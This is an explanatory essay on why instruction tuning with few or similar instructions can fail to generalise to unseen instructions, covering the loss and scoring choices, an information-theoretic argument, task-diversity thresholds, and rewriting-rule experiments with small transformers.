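# Why training on a narrow set of instructions can fail to produce zero-shot generalisation in language models

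## What instruction tuning is and what counts as an unseen instruction

Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a text-predicting language model to carry out requests, using examples that pair an instruction, and often some input, with the desired response. Developers cannot write an example for every request a user might make, so the method is of little use unless the tuned model also handles instructions that were absent from its training. Models trained on few or very similar instructions only sometimes do so.

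Models tuned on a single task can respond very differently to unseen instructions. In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) tuned the model mT5 only on entailment questions, where the answer is "True" or "False" depending on whether the second sentence follows from the first. When asked to summarise a report on a Formula One race, the tuned model answered "True". In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tuned a model only on poems, each paired with a request to write a poem of that title. When asked how the US states got their names, this model explained in prose that the names generally come from geographical features or early settlers.

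Both are cases of single-task tuning, meaning tuning on examples of one task only. Poems are richer than True/False labels, which may explain part of the difference, but the experiments also used different models and different test requests. The summary request was not strictly a zero-shot test, in which the model gets a description of the task but no worked examples, because its prompt included one. Comparing results like these requires attention to what the training does, how researchers score the answers, and what exactly is new in a "new" instruction.

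### From predicting text to answering requests

A base model is a language model that has had only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, reproduce two failures of early GPT models at this stage. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model wrote a second request, about the theory of gravity. Asked to translate "The small dog" into French, it wrote an English sentence in which the small dog crossed the road. Both outputs are reasonable continuations of the text, but neither answers the request.

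Users can partly work around this by writing a prompt whose likely continuation is the answer they want, usually by putting a few solved examples before the new case. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) noted that GPT-3 did much worse without such examples on reading comprehension, question answering and entailment. They suggested this was partly because a request without examples looks unlike the text the model learned from.

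Their remedy was instruction tuning. They took a base model with 137 billion parameters, rewrote 62 existing research datasets as instructions with answers, and trained the model on the mixture. The resulting model, FLAN, beat the base model on most of the task types they had kept out of tuning. Instruction tuning has since become the standard first step after pretraining, according to Manning's textbook chapter *Instruction Fine-tuning*.

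The training itself is ordinary next-word prediction with one restriction. For a set of *k* examples, it adjusts the model's parameters θ to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_k}{k}, \qquad \ell_i = -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid s_i, x_i)$$

Here *s* is an example's instruction, *x* is its input and *y* is the desired response. Each ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that response given the instruction and input, and the loss is the average of ℓ over all the examples. If the desired response is "True" and the model assigns it a probability of 0.5, ℓ is about 0.69. If the probability is 0.9, ℓ is about 0.11. The probability of a longer response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each conditional on the tokens before it.

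In instruction tuning, the loss is computed only on response tokens. *OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes this for its own tuning runs, where the instruction and the input serve as context and the model is not trained to predict them. The instruction therefore affects training only by changing the probability the model assigns to the response. Hewitt and colleagues left the instruction out in an experiment they call response tuning, replacing it with an empty string and training the model on the desired responses alone.

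### Templates and scores

Most of the instructions in the early research collections come from templates that researchers wrote for existing datasets, such as sentence pairs labelled for entailment. A template is one wording of an instruction with slots for the data. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?" A second template turns the dataset's numerical labels into "yes" for entailment, "maybe" for neutral and "no" for contradiction. Applying these templates to ten thousand sentence pairs produces ten thousand training examples but only one instruction, so the size of a tuning set is a poor measure of how varied its instructions are.

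Templates also affect scoring. In a classification task, where the answer is one of a few labels, researchers often compute the probability of each permitted label and take the most probable one as the model's answer, rather than letting the model write its own. This procedure is called rank classification. Wei and colleagues point out that a model can spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes", which makes the probability of the exact word "yes" lower than it should be. They therefore listed the permitted answers at the end of each classification prompt.

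A bigger problem for narrow tuning is that the same model can count as a failure or a success depending on the scoring. Suppose a model tuned on True/False questions is asked to classify a film review as "positive" or "negative", and it gives 97% of its probability to "True", 2% to "positive" and 0.5% to "negative". Left to write freely, it would answer "True", which is useless. Rank classification compares only the two allowed labels, so it would take the answer as "positive", which may well be right. *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) scored classification by label probabilities but compared the models' written summaries and questions with reference texts. In a set-up like that, an answer in the wrong format can show up only on the writing tasks. Hewitt and colleagues instead had another language model choose the better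 of two written answers.

### Grades of "unseen"

An unseen instruction is one that was not used in tuning, and it can differ from the tuning instructions in various ways. For example, a model might be tuned on one entailment dataset with the single instruction "Suppose [premise]. Can we infer that [hypothesis]?" and the answers "True" and "False". The table orders instructions that would be unseen for this model from least to most novel.

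| What is new | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Input | The trained question, about a pair of sentences absent from tuning |
| Wording | "Given [premise], should we assume that [hypothesis] is true?", still with the answers "True" and "False" |
| Label words or output format | The trained question, but with "yes" and "no" as the answers, or with the answer inside a JSON record |
| Task, within a trained type | A second entailment dataset, with other kinds of text and its own instruction |
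| Task type | "Summarise this article in one sentence" |

The top row is ordinary testing on fresh examples and involves no unseen instruction. The table includes it because a good test score sometimes shows only this kind of success. A single test can combine the middle rows. For example, *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (2026) tests models that describe how a person speaks. Their training instructions mostly call for narrative descriptions, while the 36 unseen ones include some that require strict JSON, numerical ratings or fixed lengths, so wording and output format change at once.

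Researchers use different standards for what counts as unseen. Iyer and colleagues report three levels separately: new examples of trained tasks, new tasks from trained categories, and tasks from categories held out entirely. Wei and colleagues use only the strictest level, counting a dataset as unseen only if tuning included no dataset from any group it belongs to, so they had to tune a separate model for each group they tested. Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of about 1,600 tasks, illustrates a good reason for being this strict. It has 25 entailment datasets, and as Jurafsky and Martin observe, a model trained on 24 of them has already seen entailment before it is tested on the 25th.

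Even strict grouping depends on a judgement about which tasks are similar. Webson and colleagues call the categories fuzzy and sort their datasets by the form of the task rather than by the skill it needs. Wei and colleagues removed paraphrase detection from tuning whenever they tested entailment, because the two tasks are closely related. Test examples can also share exact text with training examples. Iyer and colleagues searched for shared runs of 13 words or more, and inspected by hand about 14,000 pairs of tasks in which the overlap affected more than 1% of the test set.

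A new task type nearly always brings a new wording and output format. When the entailment-tuned model answered "True" to a request for a summary, everything in the table had changed, so we can't tell from the wrong answer alone which change caused it. The model may have lost the ability to summarise, or only the tendency to write more than one word.

An instruction also counts as "unseen" if it was absent from tuning, even if the model met similar text in pretraining. Webson and colleagues mention websites of trivia questions and answers, which serve as training data for question answering whether or not anyone intended them to. Hewitt and colleagues likewise note of their own results that recipe requests are absent from a model's poetry tuning, though hardly unfamiliar from its pretraining. They repeated their experiments on a second base model, OLMo, because its developers had not deliberately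 included instruction data in its pretraining.

*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) separates performing a new task from overriding a familiar one on request. Tests of overriding do not fit the table. For example, a model tuned to classify sentiment might get a film review with an instruction to name the language it is written in. The review suggests the old task, so only a model that uses the instruction will answer correctly. Most of the well-known evaluations, including FLAN's, measure performance on new tasks and do not test this conflict.

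### What "diverse instructions" can mean

The usual advice for getting a model to generalise is to make the training instructions more diverse. Researchers use "diverse" in at least five senses, and a tuning set can be diverse in one sense but not in another.

The number of tasks in an instruction-tuning dataset is easy to confuse with the number of wordings per task. Iyer and colleagues count 1,613 tasks with one wording each in Super-NaturalInstructions, and 70 tasks with an average of 8.5 wordings each in the FLAN collection. They also group tasks by type, with 76 categories in Super-NaturalInstructions and 12 in FLAN. A set of forty sentiment datasets would have many tasks but only one type. *Only-IF* (2024) extends the idea of task types to whole domains, and argues that training has to span multiple domains.

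It is harder to decide whether an instruction's meaning is new. Ten paraphrases of "Is this review positive?" differ only in wording. To increase diversity, Wei and colleagues added up to three templates per dataset that reverse the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one. These templates use the same data but give the instruction a new meaning. Iyer and colleagues, who reused these collections, deleted such templates because they blurred the task categories. *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024) treats the range of meanings as a factor that matters in addition to the number of instructions.

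Output format can vary independently of the task. Iyer and colleagues show one test item, about the likely effect of setting off a bomb, as it appears in several collections. The correct response is "1" in Super-NaturalInstructions and "The bomb exploded." in FLAN. Conversely, a dozen classification tasks with very different instructions may all have one-word answers. Wang and colleagues use "format" broadly, to cover the language, length, style, punctuation and capitalisation that the responses have in common. They use "format specialisation" to mean a tuned model's tendency to answer every request in the format of its training task.

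All these counts involve a trade-off, because with a fixed number of training examples, covering more instructions leaves fewer examples of each. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) study this trade-off in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*. The extreme case is the fixed instruction (some papers say "frozen prompt"), which stays the same in every training example, so instruction diversity is zero in every sense even if the inputs vary a great deal.

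### Three explanations

On one view, instruction tuning teaches the model a general skill of following instructions, which it can then apply to instructions it was not trained on. Jurafsky and Martin call this a form of meta-learning, and Webson and colleagues describe it as the leading hypothesis but do not endorse it. Narrow training would then fail because a handful of instructions is too few to learn the skill from.

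On the elicitation account, a model learns to match responses to instructions during pretraining, and tuning only brings this ability out. Hewitt and colleagues favour this account and suspect that very simple changes to a base model's word probabilities are enough. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) cites related findings that tuning mostly shifts stylistic words, while the knowledge in the answers comes from the base model. If this account is right, narrow training could succeed, provided that it does not also teach the model a habit that masks the ability.

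Tuning may instead teach particular output formats and skills that transfer only to tasks similar to the trained ones. Yang and colleagues found that models tuned on classification typically fail at tasks that require them to write text, yet often improve on other datasets of the same classification type. If so, success on an unseen instruction would depend on how similar it is to the training tasks, and adding tasks would help mainly by making it more likely that a new instruction resembles one of them.

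## What the training objective requires when instructions are few

A model tuned only on entailment questions can learn to ignore the instruction and answer from the sentence pairs alone, because the task is the same in every training example. The loss formula shows how much a model can lower its loss on a given tuning set by using the instruction, and for narrow sets that reduction is often zero.

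### When ignoring the instruction costs nothing

The loss averages −log *p*(*y* | *s*, *x*) over the training examples. With unlimited data, the lowest average any model can reach is the conditional entropy H(Y | X, S), which measures how uncertain the response Y remains for someone who has both the input X and the instruction S. A model that ignores the instruction can at best reach H(Y | X). The difference between these two minimums is the conditional mutual information:

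$$H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, S) = I(Y; S \mid X)$$

Using the instruction can lower the loss per example by at most this amount. If it is zero, a model that ignores the instruction can reach the same minimum loss as one that uses it.

A fixed instruction makes it zero, since something that never changes carries no information. It is also zero when the input reveals the task. Suppose a tuning set contains film reviews, always with a question about sentiment, and sentence pairs, always with a question about entailment. The set has two instructions, but a model can tell from the input alone which kind of answer to give. Both cases follow from an inequality that *LangForce* (2026), a paper on robot control, applies to robots that take spoken-style commands:

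$$I(Y; S \mid X) \le H(S \mid X)$$

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction for someone who has seen only the input. This uncertainty tends to be low in collections built from existing datasets, because each dataset has its own kind of text. Even Wei and colleagues' reversed templates don't fully solve this. The input is a sentiment label when the instruction is to write a film review, and a review when the instruction is to judge one, so a model can still infer the task from the input.

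Training rewards a model for using the instruction only if the data pair the same inputs with different instructions that call for different answers. Suppose the same film reviews appear with two equally likely questions, "Is this review positive?" and "Does the reviewer recommend seeing the film?", and the correct answers differ on 30% of the reviews. A model can answer correctly on the other 70% without the question. On the 30%, "yes" and "no" are each correct half the time, so a model that ignores the question does best by giving each a probability of 0.5. It then gets 15% of all examples wrong, and its loss is one bit (0.69 in natural logarithms) on each of these reviews, or 0.3 bits per example on average. A model that uses the question can avoid this loss, so the total incentive to use it is 0.3 bits per example.

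The incentive to read the question shrinks if one question dominates. If nine in ten examples ask whether the review is positive, the best model that ignores the question is wrong on only 3% of examples, and its loss averages about 0.14 bits per example.

Paraphrases add nothing to it. Split the instruction into its meaning M and its wording W, and the information splits too:

$$I(Y; M, W \mid X) = I(Y; M \mid X) + I(Y; W \mid X, M)$$

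The last term is zero, because the right answer to a question does not depend on its wording. The total therefore stays at 0.3 bits with twenty wordings of each film question, and at zero with twenty wordings of a single question, even though a reader who saw only the review would have 4.3 bits of uncertainty about which wording came with it.

### Models that take the shortcut

Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, found this failure in meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt to a new task from a few examples. The examples serve the same purpose as the instruction in instruction tuning. Researchers who train image classifiers this way normally shuffle the labels between tasks, so that the same handwritten character is class 3 in one task and class 11 in the next, and the model needs the examples to tell which. Yin and colleagues kept each character's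 label fixed. With 20 classes and one example of each, a standard method, MAML, then classified only 7.8% of new characters correctly, compared with 5% for guessing. Its accuracy on the training tasks was high before it adapted to their examples, which indicates that it had learned to do without them. When the researchers penalised the amount of task information stored in the model's weights, accuracy on new characters rose to 83.3%.

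Their simplest experiment used sine curves of different heights. Two methods learned to fit new curves from a few points. When the researchers added a code for each curve's height to the input, the points became redundant during training, so both methods stopped using them and did badly on new heights.

Robot policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, are an example with actual instructions. LIBERO is a collection of simulated household tasks, and the ten tasks in one of its suites, LIBERO-Goal, share the same scene. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) reports that a policy trained without instructions succeeds there about 9% of the time, roughly the rate expected from picking a goal at random. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a policy trained with instructions on four LIBERO suites together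 and then tested with unreadable ones. It succeeded 10% of the time on LIBERO-Goal but 100% of the time on LIBERO-Object, where the layout of the scene predicts the task. The same policy had learned to depend on the instruction in LIBERO-Goal and disregard it in LIBERO-Object.

### Looking up instructions instead of reading them

A tuning set can require a model to use the instruction without requiring it to understand the instruction. In the film example, a model needs only one bit to tell the two questions apart. It could reach zero training loss by checking whether the word "recommend" appears and applying one of two memorised functions. If it were then asked whether the reviewer recommends the book over the film, it would still answer whether the reviewer recommends the film.

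A model that uses lookup treats each instruction as a key to a separately learned function. General reading means working out what to do from the words of the instruction, including combinations of words absent from tuning. Lookup needs only log₂ *K* bits from the prompt to distinguish *K* equally common instructions, which is 10 bits for 1,024 instructions. Paraphrases may stop a model from relying on one particular word, but they only add keys to the same *K* functions.

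The training data do not determine how a model responds to a new instruction. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) formalise this in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, where they call an instruction "unsupported" for a task if training never paired the two, however common its words are elsewhere. Their example is "revert", which can mean "reply" in Indian English but means "undo" in programming text. A model's response to an unsupported instruction depends on how the model happens to extend what it learned.

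Worked examples in the prompt can make up for this. Under Tong and colleagues' assumptions, an odd instruction used consistently biases the model by a fixed amount, while the evidence from *N* examples grows with *N*. The error therefore shrinks exponentially with *N*, apart from any error in how the real model approximates their idealised one. This result holds only for sufficiently large *N*, and a zero-shot prompt has *N* = 0, so it has no examples to outweigh a misread instruction.

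### How many tasks make the general rule cheaper

Lookup requires a model to learn every function separately, so the amount it must learn grows with the number of tasks, whereas a general rule takes the same amount of learning however many tasks there are. This suggests that a model should switch from lookup to a general rule at some number of tasks, and several groups have built small settings in which they can calculate or measure that number. Nearly all of them study in-context learning, where the prompt conveys the task through examples rather than a description. Their results are therefore evidence about lookup and general rules, but they apply to instructions only by analogy.

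Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive the costs directly. Their artificial documents come from *D* topics, each a random set of probabilities over *V* words, and every document consists of *T* words drawn from one topic. The model has to predict the next word. It can store all *D* topics and infer which one it is looking at, or it can simply count the words so far and predict each in proportion to its count plus one, which works for any topic. With *N* training documents, the extra loss that comes from having limited data is approximately

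$$\text{lookup: } \frac{D(V-1)}{2NT} \qquad\qquad \text{general rule: } \frac{V^2}{2NT}$$

In each case this is the number of quantities to learn divided by twice the number of training words. With 32 words and 512 topics, lookup has 15,872 quantities to learn and the general rule has 1,024. The general rule appears first if *D* is much larger than *V*/2*G*, where *G* is how much the rule lowers the average loss compared with guessing all words with equal probability.

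Small transformers trained from scratch behaved as the theory predicts. With 64 words and 32 topics, they learned lookup and did worse than uniform guessing on new topics. With 8,192 topics, they learned the general rule, but once the number of training words exceeded *D* × *V*, they switched to lookup and their performance on new topics fell.

That reversal may not carry over to instruction tuning. Lookup eventually wins here because knowing the exact topics gives better predictions than counting does. When an instruction states its task completely, lookup has no such advantage, because a model that reads instructions in general can reach the same minimum loss. The early competition between the two strategies seems more relevant to instruction tuning.

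The best-known threshold comes from *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023). Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, **w**. The prompt contains up to 16 pairs (**x**, *y*), where *y* is the weighted sum **w**·**x** plus noise, and the model has to predict *y* for each new **x**. Lookup here means averaging the training tasks' **w**s, weighting each by how well it fits the pairs so far. The general rule is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates **w** from the pairs and is optimal for tasks drawn from the full range.

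With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched lookup, doing well on trained tasks and poorly on new ones. Beyond that, it began to beat lookup on new tasks. Raventós and colleagues place the threshold much higher, between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, because they define it by the effect of adding data. More examples of the same tasks moved the model closer to ridge regression above the threshold, but below it they moved the model away and made it worse at new tasks. By analogy, if a tuning set has few tasks, collecting more examples of each could make generalisation worse.

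The threshold also depends on the model and the problem. It was only 2¹¹ to 2¹² for a smaller transformer, it doubled each time the length of **w** doubled, and it fell when the researchers penalised large weights.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed number of Markov chains, ten-state random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Models trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorised them, while those trained on more first learned a general rule and then, if training continued, switched to memorising. The researchers estimate that beyond roughly 7,000 chains this switch would never happen, because the network lacks the capacity to store and retrieve so many.

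They explain the lower threshold as a race between learning the general rule and memorising the chains. The general rule takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorising gets slower as chains are added. To test this, they slowed the learning of the general rule, and the threshold roughly doubled. They then fed the identity of the current chain directly into the network, which speeds up memorising, and the threshold rose about tenfold. In instruction tuning, an instruction can identify the task in the same way. If the analogy holds, a model may need many more tasks to stop relying on lookup when each prompt names its task than when it has to infer the task from examples.

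Other work finds the same pattern but does not agree on how many tasks are needed. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, predicted the behaviour of transformers in three toy settings by trading off how well each strategy fits the data against how complex it is. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), loss on test data rises during training when tasks are few and falls steadily when they are many. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a sharp transition when the number of tasks equals the dimension of the problem, in a simplified model that can be solved exactly. Applied naively to Raventós and colleagues' eight-number problem, that result would put the threshold at eight tasks, not 16,384. None of these figures should therefore be read as the number of instructions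 that a tuning set needs. Zhang and colleagues' rewriting-rule experiments are closer to instruction tuning, since their prompts state the rule.

### Which tasks, and not only how many

A large number of tasks does not help if they all exercise the same abilities. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, prove a version of this for models that compute a shared set of features from the input and then apply a small task-specific function. Training on *t* tasks with *n* examples each teaches the features, and *m* examples of a new task then teach its function. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the extra error on the new task is at most

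$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C_H + t\,C_F}{nt}} + \sqrt{\frac{C_F}{m}}$$

Here *C*<sub>H</sub> and *C*<sub>F</sub> measure the complexity of the features and of the task functions, and ν measures the diversity of the training tasks. ν limits how much worse a flawed set of features can be on the worst new task than on the average training task. If the task functions are linear, each is a list of weights on the features, and ν is greater than zero only if the training tasks' lists together span the feature space. Suppose there are three features and every training task uses only the first two. Then ν is zero and the bound gives no guarantee. Adding more tasks of the same kind would not change that.

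The theorem assumes that all tasks share the same distribution of inputs and that the model can represent the true features. It also requires fresh examples of the new task. In the zero-shot case the number of these examples, *m*, is zero and the second term is infinite, so the theorem does not guarantee zero-shot success, though it does explain why narrow training can leave features unlearned.

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) separates the effect of the number of training tasks from the effect of their spread in the regression setting. When the vectors **w** for the training tasks covered only a limited range of directions, a model trained on many tasks could solve new ones within that range but still fail outside it. Models generalised to nearly all directions once the range reached about 120 degrees, and this threshold hardly changed with the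 dimension of the problem or the depth of the network.

A learner can generalise from a small set of training tasks to a much larger set if the tasks are built from shared parts. In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider tasks made of *T* steps, each with *D* options, which gives *D*<sup>T</sup> possible tasks. They prove that a learner trained on *D* ln(100*DT*) randomly chosen tasks can identify any of the *D*<sup>T</sup> with probability at least 98%. This number of tasks is large enough that every option is likely to appear at every step. A random task omits a particular option at a particular step with probability 1 − 1/*D*, so *n* tasks all omit it with probability at most *e*<sup>−n/D</sup>. There are *DT* pairs of option and step, so with *n* = *D* ln(100*DT*) the chance that any pair is missing is at most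 1%.

The theorem assumes unlimited data for each training task, options that the learner can tell apart, and enough examples of the new task at test time. It also concerns an idealised learner, so the researchers tested it with transformers on parity tasks, where the model must determine whether a secret selection of bits contains an odd number of ones. With 15 bits and 7 of them secret, training on 122 tasks gave over 95% accuracy on about 6,400 others. This worked only if the model wrote out the running result after each secret bit. In a smaller version without those intermediate steps, accuracy on new tasks stayed barely above chance however many tasks the model trained on.

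Coverage mattered more than quantity. In tasks with three secret positions out of ten, Abedsoltan and colleagues removed every training task that contained both position 4 and position 6, and the model still got 96.2% on the missing combination. When they instead removed every task with position 5 as the second secret position, accuracy on those tasks was 45.6%, no better than guessing. The model could recombine parts only if it had seen each of them in training. By this reasoning, a handful of classification tasks is a poor basis for summarisation, because none of them requires a long answer.

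### What a model does when the data leave it free

If I(Y; S | X) is zero, the instruction S adds no information about the output Y once the input X is known. A model that uses the instruction and one that ignores it can then both reach the minimum loss. The information argument does not predict what a pretrained model will do in this case, because that depends on where training starts and how it proceeds.

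Unlike most of the toy models above, which start from random weights and can't read anything, a base model may already be partly able to follow instructions. If it already answers the training questions correctly by reading them, the loss is near its minimum and training changes the model little. But if it answers in full sentences when the desired response is "True" or "False", training raises the probability of those two words. Nothing in the data limits this change to entailment questions, so it may spread to other requests.

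Experiments support the view that the data alone do not determine the outcome. When Yin and colleagues trained models to judge the orientation of objects, some models learned to use the examples and others learned to ignore them, depending on the random starting weights and the course of training. In the robot experiments in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, unreadable instructions reduced the success rate of a second policy, π0.5, to between 62% and 72%, while the first policy's stayed at 97% to 100% in the same setting. π0.5 had evidently stayed sensitive to instructions that the scenes made redundant, although unreadable text could also disrupt a policy simply because it is unfamiliar.

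Above the threshold, Raventós and colleagues' transformers moved towards ridge regression with more data and generalised to new tasks. They did so even though lookup would still have given a lower training loss than ridge regression.

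## Controlled experiments with rewriting rules

Transformers that learn tasks from examples in the prompt need many training tasks before they stop relying on lookup. In *Diversification Catalyzes Language Models’ Instruction Generalization To Unseen Semantics*, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2025) tested whether the same holds when the prompt states the task as a rule. They had already described much of this work in three 2024 preprints, including *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* and *Only-IF*.

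### Why use rewriting rules

Each prompt contains a replacement rule, which serves as the instruction, and a string of letters, which serves as the input. The model has to replace the leftmost occurrence of the rule's pattern and leave the rest of the string unchanged. For example, the rule aa → bac turns "caaba" into "cbacba". The task comes from Markov algorithms, which can carry out any computation by repeatedly applying an ordered list of such rules, but the models here apply only one rule, once.

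Ordinary instructions test several abilities at once. If a model answers a history question wrongly, it may have misinterpreted the question or lacked the relevant fact. A rewriting prompt contains all the information needed to answer it, so factual knowledge doesn't help. The models in the main experiments also had no pretraining, so they could not have seen the test rules before and could apply them correctly only by using the rules as stated in the prompt.

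The models did not have to read the rules during training, though. The standard strings had 50 letters and the patterns had 20, and a random string almost never contains a given 20-letter pattern. If every string contains its rule's pattern, the string alone identifies its rule. A model could recognise the pattern, recall the replacement that always goes with it, and ignore the rule in the prompt. This lookup could reach the minimum loss with ten rules or ten thousand, although each added rule gives the model more to memorise.

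### How many rules a small model needs

Zhang and colleagues trained small, six-layer GPT-2-type transformers from scratch. Every training set had one million examples, divided evenly among the rules, so a set with 100 rules had 10,000 examples of each and a set with 100,000 rules had ten of each. Because the total stayed the same, any gain from adding rules could not come from more data. They tested the models on 100,000 examples with unseen rules.

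Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never generalised, however many examples of each rule they had. Models trained on more than 1,000 always did, even with only a handful of examples per rule. The researchers also give 400 and 500 as minimum numbers of rules, and these come partly from variants of the experiment:

| Experiment | Models fail | Models succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The rule always applies | Below 300 rules | Above 1,000 rules, with a jump near 400 |
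| The rule may not apply | Below about 400 rules | Above about 400 rules |
| 1,000 rules with uneven frequencies | When fewer than about 500 rules are common enough to count | When frequencies are closer to even |
| Three kinds of restricted pattern, mixed | At 500 rules or fewer | At 5,000 rules |

The accounts are not entirely consistent. The preprints report the jump in the basic experiment at about 400 rules but then describe the 400 in the second experiment as an improvement on 500, so a difference of 100 rules between variants means little.

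The models may have stopped relying on lookup because they learned to copy the replacement from the prompt before they had memorised enough rules to do without it. Gibson and colleagues found a similar race with Markov chains. Limited capacity is probably not the reason. If the replacements are also 20 letters long, memorising one takes about 94 bits and memorising 1,000 takes 94,000 bits, while a transformer of this size has about 4.7 million adjustable parameters in its layers.

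Results near such a threshold can depend on chance. When Gibson and colleagues trained 64 models on 94 chains, each from different starting weights, some learned the general rule quickly and others never did. *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022) reports the same split near 6,000 tasks built from handwritten digits, where each run either memorised or generalised. A middling average accuracy at around 400 rewriting rules could likewise come from a mixture of complete successes and complete failures.

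The threshold may also depend on the length of training. Zhang and colleagues always went through each training set 50 times. In the regression setting, Wurgaft and colleagues found that even transformers trained on enough tasks to generalise kept moving closer to both the memorising solution and the general one as training went on. In *Facts in Stats* (2025), small transformers learned facts set in various templates. The most diverse data gave the best results only when training was long enough, and moderate diversity worked better when training was short. After training on data with little diversity, retraining only the output layer on diverse data did not restore generalisation, which suggests that these models lacked the ability rather than merely failing to show it.

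Even 1,000 rules were not enough in an experiment where every training string contained the same number of copies of the pattern, but test strings contained 1 to 20. The model still had to replace only the leftmost copy. Accuracy with 1,000 rules ranged from 28% to 71%, depending on the number of copies in training. When the training set mixed strings with 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 copies, accuracy rose to 94% with 1,000 rules and was 62% with 500. With 200 rules, accuracy was zero whether or not the number of copies varied in training. Varied inputs therefore reduced the number of rules the model needed, but it still needed a variety of rules.

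### Rules that do not apply and rules that are rare

When a rule has nothing to replace, the correct response is the unchanged string. For instance, applying iss → art to "canada" gives "canada". The researchers varied the proportion of such examples from 10% to 50%. Models trained on few rules returned every string unchanged, so they were correct only when there was nothing to replace. Models trained on more than about 400 rules handled both kinds of example, and the proportion of examples with nothing to replace made little difference.

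Copying is easy to learn because it is the same for every rule. In the researchers' illustration, a set of 100,000 examples with 100 rules and 10% inapplicable cases contains 10,000 examples of copying but only 900 replacements for each rule. The overall accuracy of a model that always copies would depend entirely on how many inapplicable cases the test contained, so the researchers scored applicable and inapplicable cases separately.

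Real tuning sets contain far more of some tasks than others. To imitate this, the researchers divided the million examples among the rules according to a power law,

$$f(x) = \alpha x^{\alpha - 1},$$

where α = 1 gives every rule the same share and smaller values are more uneven. With 10,000 rules or more, unevenness hardly mattered. With 1,000, accuracy fell sharply once α dropped below 0.2. The researchers' explanation is that rules with less than 0.1% of the examples are barely visible, which leaves the model with fewer than 500 effective rules.

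A shortage of examples cannot be the whole explanation, because 0.1% of a million is 1,000 examples. If each rule gets an equal-width slice of the curve, then at α = 0.2 the most common rule has about 25% of all examples, while the rarest still has about 200. Ten examples of each rule were enough when there were 100,000 rules. Perhaps it matters more that a few common rules account for most of the loss. A model can then do fairly well by memorising those few rules, so it has less to gain from reading the rule it is given.

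### Many rules of one kind

To separate the number of rules from their variety, Zhang and colleagues restricted the letters on both sides of each rule to patterns of a certain kind. They used three kinds, each with a number *k* that controls how restrictive it is:

- repeated letters, such as "aaabbbccc" for *k* = 3
- a repeated sequence, such as "abcabc" for *k* = 2
- a sequence that alternates with its mirror image, such as "abccbaabc" for *k* = 3.

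The researchers trained models on rules with high *k* and tested them on rules with lower *k* or no restriction. A model trained on one kind of rule could apply unseen rules of that kind with the same *k*, but its accuracy was zero at lower *k*, even with more training rules. Training on both repeated letters and repeated sequences did not help either. Models trained on a mix of all three kinds, with *k* between 3 and 6, did generalise to less restricted rules if they saw enough rules in training. Higher values of *k* made this generalisation harder.

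The restrictions allow an obvious shortcut. If every letter comes in runs of three, a model can read every third letter and write it three times, which fails when the runs are shorter. No single shortcut fits all three kinds. This would explain why the full mixture worked, but not why the mixture of two failed. The researchers do not report results for the other two pairs.

The regression models in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* showed the same limit when trained on many tasks from a narrow range of directions. Of the 480 models compared, those trained on few tasks from a wide range did badly even on new tasks inside that range. This agreement makes it less likely that the rewriting result is specific to letter patterns.

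However, all the unseen rules in these experiments require the same operation. In ordinary instruction tuning, "Replace the first {x} in {z} with {y}" would be a single template, and a thousand rules would be a thousand ways to fill its slots. A model can handle every one of the restricted rules by learning to find one piece of text and write another in its place, although the researchers call the mixture of these rules the equivalent of a diverse set of tasks. They did not test instructions that would be closer to a new task type, such as deleting the pattern or writing the string backwards. The figures of 300 and 1,000 are therefore estimates of how many different fillings a small model needs before it learns to use whatever is in the slots of one template, not of how many tasks a tuning set should contain.

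### Rewriting in pretrained models

The experiment does not carry over directly to pretrained models because, as *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* notes, most of them can already replace strings accurately. A model that learned a general operation in pretraining may not need hundreds of rules to bring it out. Zhang and colleagues had to make the task harder to see any effect of tuning.

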